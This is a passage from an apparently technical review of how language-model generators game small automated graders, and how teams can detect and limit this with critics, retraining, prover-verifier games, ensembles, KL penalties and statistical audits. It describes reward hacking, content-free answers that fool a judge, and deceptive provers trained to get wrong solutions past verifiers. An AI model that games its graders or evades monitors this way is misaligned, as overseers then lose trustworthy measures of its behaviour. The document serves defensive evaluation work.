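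### Would a critic help a smaller grader?

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their grader by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, which is closer to how many small graders work. Generators gamed the weakened grader faster. Adding a critic helped, but the critic relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations, and the grader was easily swayed. When the generator could reply to the critique, the weakened grader became almost as accurate as the normal grader with a critic. Letting the generator reply made no difference with the normal grader.

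The best evidence on a grader of known small size is less encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics without training any of the models. A stronger model solved programming or visual logic problems and defended its solution, and a weaker model graded it with or without a critic. Qwen3-4B, the only grader known to have fewer than 14 billion parameters, did not improve with a critic (its macro-F1 changed by −0.2 points, well within chance). A 20-billion-parameter grader didn't clearly improve either. Three other graders gained 7 to 16 points, mostly because they approved fewer wrong solutions.

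Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the cases with a gain from those without. The critic had to be better than the grader at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the grader had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two cases without a gain, the critic was no better than the grader, and the grader checked far less once it had a critique to read. This is only a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs of models, but a team could test both conditions on labelled outputs before starting debate training.

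The two studies measure different things. Elasky and colleagues measured the grader's accuracy on fixed solutions, while debate training may also help by changing what the generator writes. Laddha and colleagues also used fixed solutions, and found that debate among graders lowered accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those that the grader scored highest. On ten programming problems, this raised the grader's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique to each solution reversed the fall in accuracy, but choosing the most damaging critiques brought no detectable further gain. This last result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' result for critics that didn't train alongside the generator. The results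 may differ because a generator can learn to get past a fixed critic during long training, whereas selection can only choose among solutions the generator already writes. Arcadia's main tests covered only 28 problems, and its main grader had 35 billion parameters.

A critic might work well for written policies because it could quote the rule and the passage that breaks it, and the grader could check both quotes. But Kenton and colleagues warn that a grader may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one when a question has no objective answer.

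### Retraining the grader on its mistakes

Another approach is to find bad outputs that the grader wrongly approves, label them as bad and fine-tune the grader on them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this, done after a generator in training collapsed into writing answers with no content. The grader had rewarded those answers even though it had the correct ones to compare them with.

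To repair this weakness, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 problems and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which rarely contains any actual problem-solving. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set.

The table shows how often 7-billion-parameter graders approved one particular content-free answer on a set of open-ended questions.

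| Grader | False approval rate |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.3% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary examples | 10.9% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary examples and fragments | 2.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed almost half of the false approvals, and adding the fragments to the training data removed most of the rest. The fragments didn't include any of the test answers, so the grader had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. Adding them did not lower its agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers (kappa = 0.91).

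#### Why fluent errors can survive

All the fragments have the same obvious defect, a missing solution. A grader can learn to reject answers without a solution without getting better at finding mistakes in complete ones. Most of the gamed answers in Wang's experiments were complete. To reject them, a grader has to follow the steps of the solution, and more training examples may not teach a small model to do that.

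Fluent errors are also harder to collect. Anyone can label an opening sentence as "not a solution" without knowing the answer, but catching a reply that cites the right rule and then misapplies it takes a careful reader, a checking program or a better grader. If developers look only for the kinds of failure they already know, the new training data will leave out the rest.

Fine-tuning a grader can also create weaknesses, as it did for Huang and colleagues' mathematics verifier. Once the fine-tuned grader is frozen again, further training can teach the generator to exploit the grader's remaining errors.

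### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game repeats the repair, using a generator to find new mistakes each time. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and a typical grader used a thousandth of the generator's pretraining computation. Each round had two steps:

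1. Train the grader to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original generator and from earlier rounds.
2. Freeze the grader and train the generator in two roles. In the honest role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the grader, and in the deceptive role for incorrect ones that do.

The deceptive generator needed more training to fool the grader as the rounds progressed, and larger graders were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a grader that used a hundredth of the generator's computation, but graders that used a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

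#### Accuracy and readability

Kirchner and colleagues also wanted solutions that people could check. A generator trained only for correctness became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The honest generator's solutions stayed about as easy to judge as before training, but its accuracy rose less. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it reached about 60%, compared with 80% for the generator trained only for correctness.

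The method didn't work with every size of grader. Training became unstable when the grader used a ten-thousandth of the generator's computation, and a grader as large as the generator didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen training settings could also explain these failures.

#### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns to solve problems, and the translator rewrites each solution so that a grader can check it, without changing the final answer. A deceptive version of the translator argues for wrong answers. The grader had 1.5 billion parameters, and the solver and translator had 7 billion each.

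Accuracy was 57.0% for the solver alone and 56.9% with the translator, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in a version of the original game. That model may have scored lower partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee showed that the method preserves accuracy, but they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Both versions need gold labels to train the grader and the generator. Such labels are practical to obtain for school mathematics, but for a written policy a person or a stronger model would have to label new outputs in every round. Debate training avoids this labelling.

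### Using several graders as the reward

Training with several graders may reduce gaming if they make different mistakes, because a trick that fools one may not fool the others. The reward can be the average of their scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two more cautious rules from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early study of this approach. One uses the lowest score as the reward, and the other lowers the reward when the graders disagree.

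*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Groups whose members were pretrained separately with different random seeds worked better than groups whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the benefit. If J graders have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent graders would:

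effective number of graders = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between graders, four graders are equivalent to 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. In Afrin and Shihab's test, four graders were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between graders doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every grader adds 0.3 to a wrong answer's score, their scores agree as closely as before, but the average is 0.3 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that the graders' scores alone can't identify such errors, so finding them requires gold labels or another outside measure of quality.

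In another test, five graders scored 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, all from a very weak generator, and the highest-scoring answer was chosen. Using all five graders raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other way of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. The five graders still chose a correct answer for only 10% of problems, although the published figures imply that about 37% of problems had at least one correct answer among the 32.

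Apollo found that the best combinations of graders mixed model families, which suggests choosing graders from different developers. But Zhou still found gaming when he trained against a unanimous panel from three families, so mixing families doesn't stop it.

Running several graders also takes several times as much compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as one model with several scoring outputs, small add-on modules for a shared model, or several models merged into one by averaging their parameters. But the more the graders share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

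### Limiting how far the generator can move

The usual limit is a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. A larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point. If training ran until it could improve no further, the ratio of gamed to honest outputs for a prompt would be

new ratio = starting ratio × e^(score difference / β)

Suppose the grader scores gamed outputs 0.2 higher than honest ones. The table compares a rare trick, which starts at one output for every 1,000 honest ones, with a common error, which starts at one for every four.

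| β | Share of outputs with the rare trick | Share of outputs with the common error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 93% |
| 0.02 | 96% | over 99% |

A strong KL penalty keeps a generator from often using tricks that were rare before training, but it does much less against errors the generator already made often. It might have helped in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, where KL divergence surged as the answers lost their content. It would probably help less with the fluent mistakes in Wang's experiments, which the generators already made before GRPO.

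The penalty also limits real improvement. If the rare outputs in the table were better answers rather than a trick, the same β would keep them just as rare. Choosing β well therefore requires gold labels to check whether the generator is learning to comply or to game the grader.

None of the penalties that Liu and colleagues tried prevented gaming. Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty throughout, and their deceptive generators still learned to fool the graders.

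Stopping training early also limits how much the model changes, and in the Rubric Dropout experiments it would have worked better than dropping criteria at random. People who select outputs instead of training can consider fewer candidates. Afrin and Shihab show that, under certain assumptions about the errors, the part of the expected overstatement that selection can exploit is at most √(2 × ln K) times the typical size of the graders' averaged error, where K is the number of candidates. This factor is about 2.0 for 8 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000. Choosing from fewer candidates reduces the risk, but it also reduces the chance that one of them complies.

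## How should a small grader be checked before and during use?

A team should test a small grader on labelled outputs from its own application before using it, and keep testing it on newly labelled outputs for as long as the generator keeps changing. The initial test isn't enough because nobody has found a property of a grader that reliably predicts gaming (Wang's attempt was inconclusive). The audit below combines methods from separate studies, none of which tried the whole sequence on a small compliance grader.

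| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label a random sample from the intended use | Both error rates | Violations too rare to appear in the sample; mistakes the labellers share |
| 2. Split the errors by group | A language, rule or generator with many more errors | Problems in groups nobody thought to separate |
| 3. Repeat and reword items | Verdicts that depend on chance, layout or wording | Errors that are the same every time |
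| 4. Fit calibration, then test it on other labels | Scores that are too high or too low | Whether the scores will fit future outputs |
| 5. Label fresh outputs as the generator changes | Drift and gaming | Changes since the last sample |

### Labelling the first sample

The audit should cover the decision that takes effect as well as the model's verdict, because a test of the grader alone can miss a failure to use its results. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, an automatic check passed all 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model grader had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check did not use its scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule.

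Unreadable replies can cause a similar failure if the software treats them as approvals. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which tested graders with 1.7 billion parameters or more, therefore includes how unreadable replies are handled in its audit.

The sample that people label has to include approved outputs. Suppose a grader approves 900 of 1,000 outputs. People label all 100 rejected outputs and find 60 violations, then label a random 100 of the approved ones and find 4. That suggests the grader approved about 36 of 96 violations, a false approval rate of about 38%. If people had checked only the rejections, they would have found the 40 false alarms but could not have estimated how many violations the grader approved.

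Checking only low-confidence outputs has the same weakness. If 30 of the 36 scored above 0.95, a team that reviewed everything below 0.95 would miss all 30. Gaming makes this worse by raising the scores of bad outputs above the review threshold. A team can label more of the uncertain cases, but it should also check a random sample of approvals, whatever their scores.

The 38% is also very uncertain. Four violations in 100 approvals are compatible with a true share of about 2% to 10%, so the false approval rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 60%. With 50 labelled violations drawn at random and a false approval rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 6. Each group that gets its own error rate needs that many labelled violations. Violations written specially for the test are easier to collect, but they measure how well the grader catches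 invented violations, not the ones the generator produces.

### Repeating and rewording with RAND's harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for the third step, which was developed at the US research organisation RAND. A user supplies a set of outputs, a rubric and a grader. One language model rewrites the outputs, another checks the rewrites, and people can accept, edit or reject the rewrites before they go to the grader.

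| Test | What changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | The output now breaks the rubric | Opposite verdict |
| Layout | Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | Same verdict |
| Paraphrase | Wording, but not meaning | Same verdict |
| Length | The output is longer or shorter, with the same facts | Same verdict |
| Repetition | Nothing | Same verdict |
| Rating scale | New outputs written for each score | The intended score |
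| Agent records | Messages edited to break or satisfy the rubric | Violation or compliance, as intended |

These tests change the output being graded but not the grader's instructions. A team would have to add its own tests for reworded instructions and reordered checklists, because those changes altered many verdicts in the experiments by Bellibatlu and colleagues and by Dussert.

Dev and colleagues tried the harness on four large models. On HarmBench, the models gave the expected verdict in 68% of cases when nothing had changed, 50–62% after layout changes and 72% after paraphrasing. Layout changes therefore lowered the rate by 6–18 percentage points. On FORTRESS, a test about misuse, paraphrasing reduced performance more than layout changes did.

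Most of the tests used ten outputs. A grader that gets seven of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 89%, so the experiment is more useful for showing how the tool works than for ranking the models. It also isn't evidence about small graders. The cheapest model, Llama 4 Maverick, did well, but it has about 400 billion parameters. The "17B" in its label counts only the parameters it uses for each token.

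An audit should report the rates of missed violations and false flags separately, because graders with the same accuracy can differ on both. On 32 edited agent records, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both about 81% accurate, but Claude missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of the 16 compliant records, while Gemini missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. People had to edit 14 of the 16 records with violations before the test, mainly because the model that wrote them tended not to produce harmful behaviour. Generating test records automatically may therefore work worst for the violations a team most wants to test.

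### Separate labels for calibration

The fourth step needs three separate sets of labels, for fitting the correction, testing it and choosing a threshold. All versions of an example should go into the same set, to avoid the kind of overlap that may have inflated Wang and Lee's results.

### From approval rate to compliance rate

Once a team knows both error rates, it can estimate compliance from the share of outputs the grader approves. Let A be the approval rate, C the true compliance rate, T the true approval rate (the share of compliant outputs that the grader approves) and F the false approval rate. In these terms, Zhou's formula for the approval rate is

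A = C × T + (1 − C) × F

Subtracting F from both sides gives A − F = C × (T − F), so

C = (A − F) / (T − F)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a grader approves 80% of all outputs and 90% of compliant ones. If its false approval rate is 30%, the compliance rate is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 83%. If training has raised the false approval rate to 70%, the compliance rate is (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70), or 50%. A team that kept using the old error rates would still report 83%.

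#### How precise the estimate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the estimate. If n is the number of graded outputs, and people have labelled m₁ compliant and m₀ non-compliant outputs to measure the error rates, it is

[A(1 − A)/n + C² × T(1 − T)/m₁ + (1 − C)² × F(1 − F)/m₀] / (T − F)²

The first term becomes negligible when the grader scores many outputs, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. With 100 labels of each kind, the margin of error is about 9 points for the 83% estimate and about 27 for the 50% estimate. Gaming therefore also makes the estimate much less precise, mostly because the denominator, T − F, falls from 0.60 in the first case to 0.20 in the second.

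A team could instead use the same 200 labels on a random sample of outputs and report the share that comply. At 83% compliance, the margin of error would be about 5 points, which is narrower than with the grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader equally accurate on compliant and non-compliant outputs has to be right more than about 85% of the time to have any advantage over this method. At 90% accuracy, it helps only when true compliance is between about 17% and 83%. None of the graders they tested on human preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, was accurate enough.

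The correction is more useful when one set of labels is used for many batches of outputs. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of compliant outputs changes, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. Those rates can stay the same when a batch contains more violations of the usual kinds, but they change when a generator learns to produce a kind of violation that the grader tends to approve.

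#### Error rates borrowed from another generator

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a grader's verdicts with the same error rates for different models can make a comparison less accurate. The paper compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B on biology questions, with the large model Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

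The cause was that the grader was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. T − F, also called Youden's J, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each generator, the difference between the J values, and the uncertainty in that difference, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. These checks don't guarantee a good estimate, since the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions where the checks looked acceptable.

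A team that trains a generator should recheck the grader on each new version, as it would for a different generator. Thirty labelled violations from each version are enough to detect a rise in the grader's false approval rate from 30% to 70%, but detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700 from each.

Another formula, from a method called prediction-powered inference, combines fresh labels with the grader's verdicts:

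compliance = compliance in the labelled sample + λ × (approval rate on all outputs − approval rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose 80% of a labelled sample complies, and the grader approves 85% of it but only 81% of all outputs. The sample is probably a little better than average, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate drops by half the 4-point gap, to 78%. A worse grader gets a smaller λ, so if the grader becomes useless, the estimate relies on the human labels alone. Each estimate needs a new labelled sample from the current generator, which takes more labelling but avoids relying on old error rates. In Fiedler's biology test, this method got the direction right but put Gemma about 14 points ahead.

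The Rogan–Gladen formula gives no estimate if a grader approves everything, because T and F are then both 1 and the result is 0/0. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the check that failed none of their 100 conversations.

### How many approvals to audit

If a share v of approved outputs are violations, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen approvals is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on v, which is about 3/n. Finding no violations in 300 approvals therefore puts the upper bound at about 1%.

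| Approvals audited | Violations found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

An audit that finds no violations can still miss rare ones. If 0.5% of approvals are violations, a random sample of 300 approvals will contain none 22% of the time. The bound also applies only to the whole group sampled, not to each policy within it. If the 300 approvals are spread evenly over ten policies, each policy has only 30, and the bound for each is 9.5%.

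If an audit finds that 1% of approved outputs are violations, the false approval rate, which is the share of violations the grader approves, can be much higher. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are violations and the grader approves all 950 compliant ones. For 1% of its approvals to be violations, it must have approved about 10 of the 50, a false approval rate of about 20%. The audit shows how common violations are among approved outputs now, but a grader can pass it mainly because the generator rarely breaks the rules.

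A sample taken before training does not represent the outputs produced after it. Outputs should be sampled again after each change to the generator, the policy or the grading prompt, and at regular intervals during training.

### Escalating uncertain cases

With escalation, a small grader decides the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a stronger model or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Its graders predicted which of two answers people would prefer, so the results aren't direct evidence about compliance grading.

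A team first chooses how often the grader may disagree with people, for example 10%, and what chance it accepts of missing that target, for example another 10%. It then sets the threshold on a labelled sample, which had 500 items in most of the experiments:

1. Start with a very high confidence threshold and count the disagreements among the items above it.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, using the same binomial reasoning as for audited approvals.
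3. If the bound is at most 10%, lower the threshold and repeat.
4. Stop when the bound exceeds 10%, and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose 100 items are above the first threshold and the grader is wrong on 4. The upper bound is about 8%, so this threshold passes. At the next threshold, the grader is wrong on 16 of 200 items, or 8%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the team keeps the first threshold. In most of Jung and colleagues' tests, thresholds chosen by the observed error rate alone met the target in only about half of the trials.

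With several graders, each gets its own threshold, based on the items that earlier graders passed on to it. The method divides the accepted chance of failure equally among the graders.

The small grader's confidence also has to be informative, or the grader will decide very few cases. Jung and colleagues gave the grader examples of several people's preferences, one person at a time, and averaged its answers. For Mistral-7B, this reduced expected calibration error on one dataset from 37% to 8%.

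On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system decided 63% of the cases and left the rest undecided. Mistral-7B made 24% of those decisions, GPT-3.5 59% and GPT-4 17%. The system met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. When GPT-4 decided every case, it agreed with people 78% of the time.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits the average disagreement over all decided cases. Like accuracy, this is a poor target when violations are rare, because a grader that approves everything meets a 10% limit if only 5% of outputs are violations. A compliance team could apply the same method to the false approval rate instead, but it would need enough labelled violations.

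The guarantee also depends on the labelled sample and the new cases being random draws from the same mix. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this by setting thresholds on answers from some generators and applying them to answers from others. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of trials, though at the 85% target it decided 55% of cases instead of 63%.

Those generators hadn't trained against the graders. Training or selection can increase the share of violations among approvals above the confidence threshold, where they do the most harm because the small grader doesn't escalate them. Suppose 3% of these approvals were violations when the team set the threshold. If the generator learns to produce more of those violations, the share might rise to 40% without any change in the grader or the threshold.

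*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several methods on 16 sequences of questions ordered to cause trouble. A fixed threshold exceeded its risk limit in 14 of them. Learn-then-Test, a method closely related to Jung and colleagues', exceeded it in 4. The paper's own method never exceeded the limit, but in 9 of the 16 sequences it never accepted an answer. A program checked the answers exactly, so the results might be worse with a language-model grader.

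The practical response is to reset the threshold with labels from the current generator. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for drift over a moving window and recalibrating when the drift passes a limit. Recalibration takes little computation, but new labels take human time. Until they are available, the team can have people review a random share of the grader's confident approvals.

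### Choosing a second grader

A second grader helps only if it catches violations that the first misses. Suppose two graders each approve 20% of violations. If their errors are independent, only 4% of violations will be approved by both. If the second grader approves 70% of the violations that the first missed, that figure rises to 14%, and the second grader adds little. A team can measure this overlap on the labelled violations it already has.

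Agreement between many graders can be weak evidence that they are right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine graders in a panel were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight graders provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and about as much as 2.9 on a set of safety comparisons. Mixing model families helped on one dataset, but neither that nor changing the prompt style or training seed eliminated the shared errors.

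A second grader may make the same mistakes as the first, even if it is a different type. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model graders with Jev, the commercial grader that returns only a probability. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, so passing cases from one type to the other helped little.

Ideally, the second grader should also come from a different family than the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same family, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Using a stronger model doesn't guarantee reliable grades, since the outputs of Liu and colleagues' generator also misled the large model that served as their gold standard.

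A second check is more likely to be independent of the grader if it uses different evidence. For example, a program can add up a shopping basket, look up whether an agent sent a form, or search for a required warning. Where a rule needs judgement, a person is less likely to repeat the grader's mistake if they read the policy and the output without seeing the grader's score.

A team should not use its second check, whichever it chooses, for training or for selecting outputs or generator versions. If the team keeps whichever version scores best on the second grader, that grader becomes another target for gaming.
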